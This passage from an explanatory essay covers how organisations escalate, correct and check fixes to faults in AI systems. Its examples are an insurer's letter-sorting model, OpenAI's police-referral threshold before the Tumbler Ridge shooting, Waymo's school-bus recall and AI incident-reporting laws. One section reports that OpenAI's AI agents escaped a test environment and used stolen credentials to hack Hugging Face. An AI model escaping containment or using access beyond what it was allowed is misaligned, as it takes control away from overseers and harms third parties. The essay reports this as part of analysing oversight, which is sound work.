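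| Minor | The queue shows a misspelt name | 10 working days | Supplier's help desk | Supplier's named engineer | Supplier's head of product |
| Serious | Small claims wait for weeks | 2 working days | Supplier's named engineer | Supplier's head of product | Supplier's chief executive |
| Urgent | A family without heating is waiting for an emergency payment | 2 hours | Head of claims | Deputy | Supervisor on duty |

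An escalation path must also let people bypass the product's own managers. At the insurer, the clerk could write at any time to the head of internal audit, who does not report to the head of claims.

The time limits add up to the longest a report can wait for an answer, which is six working days for a serious one. The clerk's original form had no time limit and was still open after three months.

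### Ways for a report to get stuck

The person who receives a report often sets its severity, and a lower level means less work for them. It is safer to let the reporter propose a level and to require someone outside the team to approve lowering it. The level can also be too low when staff judge each case alone. One late claim for a burst pipe is minor, but twenty-three in a week are serious, so the number of similar cases should be grounds for raising the level.

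Time limits fail when a change of status counts as an answer, because the help desk can then meet every deadline by marking complaints "under review" without deciding any of them.

Limits that are harder to evade do change behaviour, at least in hospitals. England told its emergency departments to treat and then admit or discharge patients within four hours. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that this target cut waits by 19 minutes and mortality by 14% among the patients it affected. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, which is expensive, and may have admitted some of them mainly to meet the target.

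A named recipient may leave, or the whole team may disappear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that twelve executives had left the company that year, by Business Insider's count. An employee who used to take warnings to that team would have to find out who now handles them. An escalation path should therefore list roles as well as people, and someone should send a test report along it every few months.

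The duty to answer fails if the recipient can meet it by replying "we have passed this to the relevant team". The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is stricter. When staff report breaches of certain laws, their employer must acknowledge the report within seven days and say within three months what it has done or plans to do. If a worker has also reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, the worker may go public without losing the directive's protection.

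Some arithmetic shows why the bypass matters. Suppose a correct warning has to get past three managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on. It reaches the top with a probability of

0.8³ ≈ 51%

With a separate line that works half the time, the chance that at least one warning arrives would rise to about 76%, but only if the two routes are independent. If the head of internal audit starts by asking the head of claims whether the clerk's warning has merit, the second route depends on the person it was meant to bypass.

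In June 2024, OpenAI told reporters that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company was responding to "A Right to Warn", an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, which VentureBeat published. The signatories wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and the freedom to go public if those routes failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already bypassed his managers. According to his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he shared a security memo with the board after a major incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. This is only his side of the story, but staff who heard it might have hesitated to write to the board.

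### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia: two relatives at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at a school. The attacker then died by suicide. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account after conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. The warning inside OpenAI was about a user, and the dispute was over the company's threshold for calling the police.

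O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning". According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

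The letter does not mention any disagreement. According to a Wall Street Journal report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the conversations as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

Later accounts disagree about who made the decision. Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, reports that the dozen staffers themselves decided not to call. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian article. The lawsuit attributes this claim to whistleblowers who had spoken to the Journal, so most public information about the decision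 comes from one newspaper's sources. The Journal's own reporting is the best evidence that leaders made the decision, and Altman's personal role remains an allegation.

According to the Journal, the path worked until the case reached the leaders. The software raised an alert, people read the conversations, and employees who disagreed got the question to someone senior. But none of these reports mentions anywhere the employees could have taken the case after the leaders refused. The ban also made the case look settled. It stopped one account from using ChatGPT, but it did nothing about the danger that had worried the staff and did not keep the attacker off the service. OpenAI found a second account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

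OpenAI says it has since changed its threshold. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

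Any organisation that lowers a threshold should review the cases that fell just below the old one. Doing so might have led OpenAI to this case before the attack, if the new criteria already applied by then. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack, but Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. Solomon later announced that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standards, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

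### The argument for a high threshold

OpenAI defended its caution by pointing to the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. The argument is stronger than it may sound after a massacre, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 100,000 users a year write something violent enough to worry a reviewer, and that 20 of them will go on to attack someone. A strict rule refers 1,000 people to the police, including 8 of the 20. Referring everybody would include the other 12, at a cost of 99,000 more referrals, or

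99,000 ÷ 12 = 8,250

for each additional attacker. Nearly all of those people would be novelists, angry teenagers, or patients describing thoughts that frighten them. Some would find armed officers at the door, and a person in a mental health crisis may be in real danger from such a visit. Others would hear about it and stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone.

The strength of this argument depends on what the police do with a referral. The chance to prevent a school shooting may justify 8,250 referrals if a trained officer only checks whether each person is already known to the police or owns a gun, but probably not if every referral leads to a raid. A company could reduce the harm from referrals by agreeing with the police beforehand on a mild first response, and OpenAI's promised contact point might make this easier.

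The argument is also weaker for this case than for the average flagged account. About a dozen people had already discussed the conversations, some of them wanted to call the police, and OpenAI considered the violation bad enough for a ban. How much privacy would be lost by referring all cases that get this far depends on their number, which OpenAI has not given. A rule to refer them all would hardly affect ordinary users if there were five a year, but if there were five thousand, the leaders' decision in June 2025 would look more reasonable, even knowing what followed.

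*B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes British Columbia's claim in the lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is uncertain, because the RCMP, Canada's federal police, might have done nothing with the call, or might have visited in June and found no grounds to act. But even if the call would have changed nothing, the threshold was badly designed, because it required details of a plan that, as OpenAI now accepts, a user may never type.

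### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used login details they had stolen to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

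OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". Its public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), said a "thorough investigation" found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in, and it has not made public what the three did.

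The researchers give a different account, and each reports a different reason. Korbak says he was told, in a meeting and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it even though she had asked it to. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press and say that the dismissals have left colleagues "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

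An outsider cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Somebody who works closely with an outside evaluator has many chances to break a rule about sensitive information, and a company that finds such a person inconvenient has a motive to look for a violation. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private. But its remaining staff cannot tell who is right either, and they have to decide what they can safely tell METR next time.

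### Why colleagues fall silent

For decades, organisational researchers have studied why employees don't raise problems with their bosses, though not in AI companies. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees stay quiet when they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed forty employees, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had not raised an important problem with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Fewer cited fear of outright punishment.

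That fear has some basis. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the whistleblowers who were named employees, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost responsibilities as a result.

The evidence is less clear on how much a visible dismissal reduces later warnings. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to what people said they would do about wrongdoing than to what they did. Some people who say they would keep quiet evidently speak up when wrongdoing happens. None of these studies compared the number of warnings at one company before and after it fired somebody, so a lasting reluctance to raise warnings at OpenAI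 is plausible but unproven.

Silence does the most damage when few people can see a fault. Suppose each person who notices a fault has a 30% chance of reporting it, and a frightening dismissal cuts this to 10%. If ten people notice the fault, the chance of at least one report falls from 97% to 65%. If only two notice, it falls from 51% to 19%. Customers will notice a flattering chatbot even if staff stay silent, but perhaps only two or three engineers can see that a monitoring tool has stopped working.

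A company that has to dismiss someone in a safety role can limit the harm by stating which rule the person broke and what staff can still safely do. OpenAI's staff would learn more from "You may send METR anything on this list without asking" than from a general assurance that the company welcomes disagreement.

### Laws that require a report

If nobody inside the organization will act, an outside body may. Three rules in force require some AI developers to report serious incidents, and a fourth is due to take effect in January 2027. The rules differ most in what the recipient can do with the report.

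| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | What the authorities can do | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | Applicable since August 2026, but with little to apply to until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
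| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
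| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

Article 73 also requires the developer to investigate the incident and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. The American laws have shorter deadlines for the worst cases, but neither gives the office that receives the report the power to take a model out of use.

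None of these laws would have required OpenAI to call the Canadian police in June 2025, even if all of them had applied by then. The fact that people confide in ChatGPT does not make it a high-risk system under the EU's list. California's law covers "critical safety incidents", such as injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a loss of control over a model, and a user describing a shooting is not one. The laws would not help the insurer's clerk either, because delayed household claims fall far below all their thresholds.

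Protection for employees who report is similarly narrow. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to an evaluator such as METR. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and OpenAI's leaders may not have broken any law by not calling the police.

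SB 53 has better rules for what happens inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform their directors every quarter. If the report accuses a director or officer, that person does not receive the quarterly update. In effect, the law requires a written answer and a bypass, but only for catastrophic risks.

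In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Recipients must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive applies to a wide range of workers, including contractors and former employees. But the report must concern a breach, and there are few breaches of the high-risk rules to report until December 2027.

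### Corrections or filings

Tumbler Ridge shows that outside pressure can win promises from a company, but that binding law and outside verification follow more slowly. Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and came away on February 24 disappointed at the lack of concrete changes. The justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary's letter containing OpenAI's promises came two days later. On the day of the meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to put chatbots under a binding law. No such law backs OpenAI's promises, and nobody outside the company has verified that it keeps them.

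The formal routes have mostly produced disputes over documents. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province sued on September 21, seeking damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The provincial privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and by October 30 OpenAI was challenging the order (paNOW, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar after the Hugging Face break-in, American lawmakers asked OpenAI for information and complained that it had not released the relevant logs. The province's lawsuit could still force a change, but it may take years.

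A regulator moves much faster if the company needs its permission to operate. On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and dragged her about six metres. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, which took the driverless cars off the road. Cruise had also filed the crash reports that federal rules required, but the early ones left out the dragging, and it later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

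No comparable statistics exist for AI systems in general. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish annual anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, but these may not show whether a developer fixed anything. The news-based collections that Popchanovska and colleagues analysed record announced responses without verification.

Workplace safety offers better evidence, which supports some kinds of outside pressure. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for state inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more in the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The inspectors could enter the workplace, see hazards, order repairs and impose fines. Publicity can also work. Johnson (2020) found that when the federal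 safety agency named an employer with a large fine in a press release, compliance at other workplaces nearby improved as much as it would have after 210 inspections, apparently because managers did not want to be named next.

Managers learned from inspectors and press releases about specific faults they could fix, such as a missing guard on a saw. An AI developer may not know how to remove a fault, so the same pressure could produce more paperwork and fewer repairs. Pressure should work best on decisions that a company can change at once, such as a referral threshold or whether a feature stays on.

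The insurer's customers may have the most useful outside route for escalating a complaint. If the insurer is British, it generally has eight weeks to give a final answer to a customer's complaint. After that, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the insurer to pay and whose decision is binding on the insurer if the customer accepts it. But each decision settles one customer's claim and does not change the model.

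The clerk uses the escalation path in the contract instead. The named engineer does not reply within two working days, so the request goes to the supplier's head of product, who answers in writing that the next release will include a switch for letters. When the release arrives, the supplier's software automatically closes the ticket and marks it "resolved", before any letter has gone through the new switch.

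## Checking that the correction worked

The supplier's software closed the insurer's ticket because an engineer had finished writing the switch. The release left it off by default so that customers who had not asked for it would notice no difference. Nobody at the insurer turned it on, and the next Friday the clerk counted nineteen misplaced letters.

A closed ticket records only that somebody finished a task. To learn whether the fault is gone, the insurer needs three checks, and their results can differ. A *change check* confirms that the new version or setting is running everywhere it should be. A *fault check* shows whether the fault still occurs in later cases. A *remedy check* shows whether the people already harmed got what they were owed.

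The insurer has failed the change check. Even after it turns on the switch, it could fail the fault check, because letters that customers photograph and email might bypass the switch. It would also still owe a remedy to the customers whose claims were in the slow queue all winter.

Many organisations stop after the change check, which is quick and can be done by the engineers themselves. (The Dutch safety professionals were less likely to think evaluation went well than any other stage.) The fault check takes longer, and whoever does it should not rely on the engineers' account of the cause, which may be incomplete.

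### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem with a fault it had diagnosed and repaired within weeks. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out while stopped for children.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on.

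The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought other incidents had very likely occurred, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On October 30, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the fix reached all the affected cars between November 5 and November 17.

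Lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo on November 20 that cameras on the district's buses had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. By Waymo's own chronology, the rollout only began on November 5, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet been updated.

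The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later Tanya Topka, who ran NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). It had not stopped, and the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, says in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". On December 1, after the rollout had finished, another Waymo car passed a bus whose lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Sneed in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*.

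Waymo defended continuing to operate by citing its overall safety record. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that also holds near schools in the morning, a shutdown would have moved some passengers into cars more likely to hit a child. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's 19 violations are a tiny share of the little over 7,000 in Austin's district that School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports.

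But the crash figure, like the head of claims's chart, is an average over all driving, so it shows little about how the cars behaved at school buses. Nineteen out of 7,000 is also low only if Waymo's cars made up a larger share than that of the traffic meeting those buses. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning".

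The two sides argued over whether to have a shutdown of about eight hours a day or no restriction at all. A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops during those hours, might have suited both. Waymo used a similarly limited restriction the next spring, after one of its empty taxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Transport Topics reports that the company limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur while it worked on more software.

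Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The recall brought no new repair, because every affected car had already had the update for three weeks. In effect, Waymo reported a successful change check. It counted 12 citations related to the fault, the last on November 14, and no collisions.

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advised the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

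This fault differed from the one Waymo had described in its recall. In January the car stopped correctly, but a person gave it a wrong answer. An engineer who checked only whether cars still classed themselves as obstructions could have reported a complete success, even though the children boarding the bus faced the same danger. A fault check should therefore count the harm that the original reporter saw, whatever its cause.

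By January 23, when the safety board opened its investigation, the district had documented 23 violations (Education Week, 2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, a review of whether a recall repair was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and it marked the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*). Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

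Nobody was hit, so a remedy check had little to find. However, the recall rules did not require Waymo to tell the people who had been in danger. Carmakers normally have to notify the owners of recalled cars, but Waymo owned all of these itself, so it told the regulator that no notices were necessary.

A later Waymo repair may have had a similar problem. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and it began updating them on June 16, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). On November 17 California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the order to "recent freeway construction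 zone encounters". Those encounters may have had another cause, but this time the cars had to stay off the freeways while people found out.

### How long a fault has to stay away

It sounds damning that most of the school bus incidents came after the repair, but the period after the repair was also much longer. The faulty software was widespread for about two months. In the year that followed, school buses ran for perhaps eight. If nothing had changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. Suppose that the real share, which is confidential, was 60%. The monthly rate after the repair, as a fraction of the rate before, would then be

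(60 ÷ 8) ÷ (40 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.38

so the incidents would have become more than 60% rarer. This assumes that NHTSA heard of incidents equally well throughout, and that the number of cars stayed the same. With a growing fleet, the improvement per car would be larger.

A better comparison would use the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked for that number, car by car, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Engineers can use it to work out how long a fault must be absent before they should believe it has become rarer.

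Suppose that a fault strikes once in 1,000 encounters. Even if the repair did nothing, a run of clean encounters could be luck. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is about 2,995. So it takes roughly 3,000 clean encounters before anyone can say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 1,000. Statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*, because the number needed is about three divided by the old rate.

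| Old rate of the fault | Clean encounters needed | Time for a deployer with 150 encounters a week | Time for a service with 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 weeks | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 20 weeks | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Almost 4 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 38 years | 30 days |

A small deployer can almost never confirm on its own that a rare fault has become less common. It has to rely on the developer, who sees cases from every deployer, or on other deployers willing to pool their cases.

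Passing this test shows only that the fault has become less frequent. Showing that it has become ten times rarer takes ten times as many encounters without a repeat. A useful repair can also fail the test, since one that halves the rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a repeat. If the fault recurs once, the engineer needs about 4,700 encounters in total, with no second recurrence, to conclude that it has become less frequent.

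Austin's figures allow a rough version of the test without a count of encounters. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the rule requires two school weeks without a violation, and Waymo did not achieve that at first. The district's count rose by four in the roughly six school weeks between the lawyers' letter and January 23, compared with the nine expected at the old rate. If the rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer would have been 5% to 6%, so violations had probably become rarer but had not stopped.

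If Waymo has really had no citations since March, the later record is much better evidence. The spring and autumn terms contain far more than two school weeks, enough to show that the rate is well below that of autumn 2025. The summer months add little, because few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera and someone willing to issue the ticket, so the claim is strongest for places like Austin, where both exist.

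The insurer's fault is common enough that the correction is easy to test. Twelve of the 150 letters each week were misplaced, a rate of 8%, so 36 letters in a row with none misplaced are enough to show that the rate has fallen. That many letters arrive in little more than a day.

For rarer faults, engineers can shorten the wait by recreating the conditions in which the fault appeared. If a fault that occurs once in 1,000 ordinary encounters occurs once in five staged ones, 14 clean trials are enough. The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December 2025, apparently to help its cars recognise the buses' signals. But staged trials cover only the conditions that somebody has thought of, and those might not have included the remote assistant's mistake.

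Until there have been enough encounters to confirm the repair, the accurate status for a rare fault is "repaired, watching for repeats", with the number of encounters still needed. If the fault is dangerous, the restriction should stay in place for at least part of that time. If the owner finds this too expensive, that is a good reason to pay for staged trials.

### What hospitals do after an incident report

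Some corrections are unlikely to pass a fault check no matter how long anyone waits. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, grades corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The table uses the department's grades, but the AI examples are analogies and their grades are untested.

| Grade | Actions in a hospital | Possible equivalents for an AI system |
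|---|---|---|
| Weak | Retraining, reminders, new policies, warning labels, asking a second person to check | A disclaimer, a note telling staff to check the output, an added line in the system prompt, a person who approves each answer |
| Intermediate | Checklists, more staff, changes to software | A retrained model, a filter on outputs, fewer cases per reviewer |
| Strong | Redesigned rooms or equipment, a device that makes the error physically impossible, removal of the hazard | A disabled function, a tool or permission taken away from an agent, a payment system that refuses sums above a limit |

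On this scale, Waymo's update was an intermediate action. The remote assistant was a weak one because it relied on a second person checking. A line in the system prompt is also a weak action because it resembles a memo to nurses. The model will usually follow it, but nothing prevents the error when it does not.

Hospitals mostly recommend actions in the lower grades. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Peter Hibbert and colleagues, 2018) examined all 227 investigations of the most serious incidents at public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria from 2010 to 2015. These produced 1,137 recommendations, of which 48% were weak, 44% intermediate and only 8% strong. Of the 227 investigations, 165 produced no strong recommendations.

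Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found much the same in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, a study of 302 investigations over eight years at an American medical centre. Training was the most common solution, followed by changes to a process and reinforcement of existing policy. The same types of incident kept happening despite repeated investigations. Training is popular because it is cheap, nobody has to give up a piece of equipment, and a manager can record it as complete on the day the course ends.

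Charitini Stavropoulou, Carole Doherty and Paul Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that incident reports had led hospitals to change their settings or procedures, but little that patients did better as a result. Using Argyris's distinction, they found hardly any double-loop learning. Many of the studies were not designed to detect an effect on patients, so the review is only weak evidence that reporting fails.

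Hibbert and colleagues graded investigators' recommendations rather than their outcomes, and the grades rest largely on expert judgement. One of the better tests of a strong action comes from the American hospital system that devised the scale, which had staff on psychiatric wards use a checklist to find and remove physical hazards. Bradley Watts and colleagues (2017) reported that suicides on the wards fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions and stayed low for years. The study had no randomised control group, and other care changed over the same period, but training courses seldom show comparable results.

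A strong action can still be the wrong choice, since disabling the wrong function leaves the fault in place. For a mild fault that users can easily spot, such as a misspelt street name in a draft letter, a disclaimer may be enough. The grades are most useful as a warning. When the only response to a serious fault is a reminder or a disclaimer, the organisation should expect the fault to recur and plan a longer fault check.

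### Measures an organisation could publish

When outsiders want to know whether an organisation corrects its AI systems, it usually tells them how many reports it received or promises that it takes reports seriously. Four other figures would be more informative, but a determined manager could improve all four without correcting anything.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How to game it | A safeguard |
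|---|---|---|---|
| Time to containment | Median time from filing until the harm stops, over all confirmed faults | Leave out faults that are still uncontained, start the clock at triage, or count a disclaimer as containment | Include open cases, and have the software record the filing time |
| Share of reports with a recorded decision | Reports with a dated decision, a reason and a name, divided by all reports more than 30 days old | Paste in the same reason every time, or relabel complaints as "general feedback" | Publish how many reports staff merged or relabelled |
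| Recurrence rate | Repeats per 1,000 encounters after the repair, beside the rate before | Define the fault so narrowly that repeats count as new, discourage reports, or add easy cases to the encounters | Define the fault by its harm, and use a source of reports that the organisation does not control |
| Share of reporters told the outcome | Reporters who got a specific answer, divided by all who left contact details | Send everyone an automatic message that the ticket is resolved | Ask reporters whether the fault is gone |

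Leaving out open cases is probably the most common of these tricks, and people do it without meaning to. Suppose an organisation confirms 100 faults, contains 40 of them within a day and has not contained the other 60. The average time to containment for those 40 is under a day. The organisation should instead report that the median for all 100 cannot be calculated yet, because more than half are still uncontained.

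Waymo's January 12 violation counts as a repeat only if the fault is defined as passing a stopped school bus for any reason. The school district's cameras made that definition hard to avoid because they recorded every pass. Few deployers of AI have an outside party already recording what their systems do, so they may have to pay someone to do it.

Telling reporters the outcome affects how many faults the organisation hears about later. For *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals. About 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses said that a lack of feedback kept them from reporting. Feedback has to come with some action, or asking for reports may backfire, as it seems to have done in the hospitals Tucker and Singer studied. Reporters who learn the outcome are also the easiest people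 to ask to check the correction, because they already know what the fault looks like.

The figures are harder to game if somebody outside the project audits a sample. Twice a year, an internal auditor could pick 50 closed reports at random and repeat the change, fault and remedy checks on each. If five were not corrected, the share of uncorrected cases among all closed reports is probably between 3% and 22%. If all 50 pass, then by the rule of three, the share is probably no more than about 6%. The audit might take two weeks, a modest amount of work to find out whether reports marked "resolved" were corrected.

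At the insurer, the head of claims turns on the switch, and 150 letters go to a person in the first week. The clerk finds none of them wrongly in the slow queue. The clerk then spends two afternoons looking up the letters delayed before the Friday counts began, about twelve a week for four months. The insurer has since paid all but eleven of these claims, which number about 190. One of the eleven is for a leaking ceiling, and the clerk reopens the ticket.
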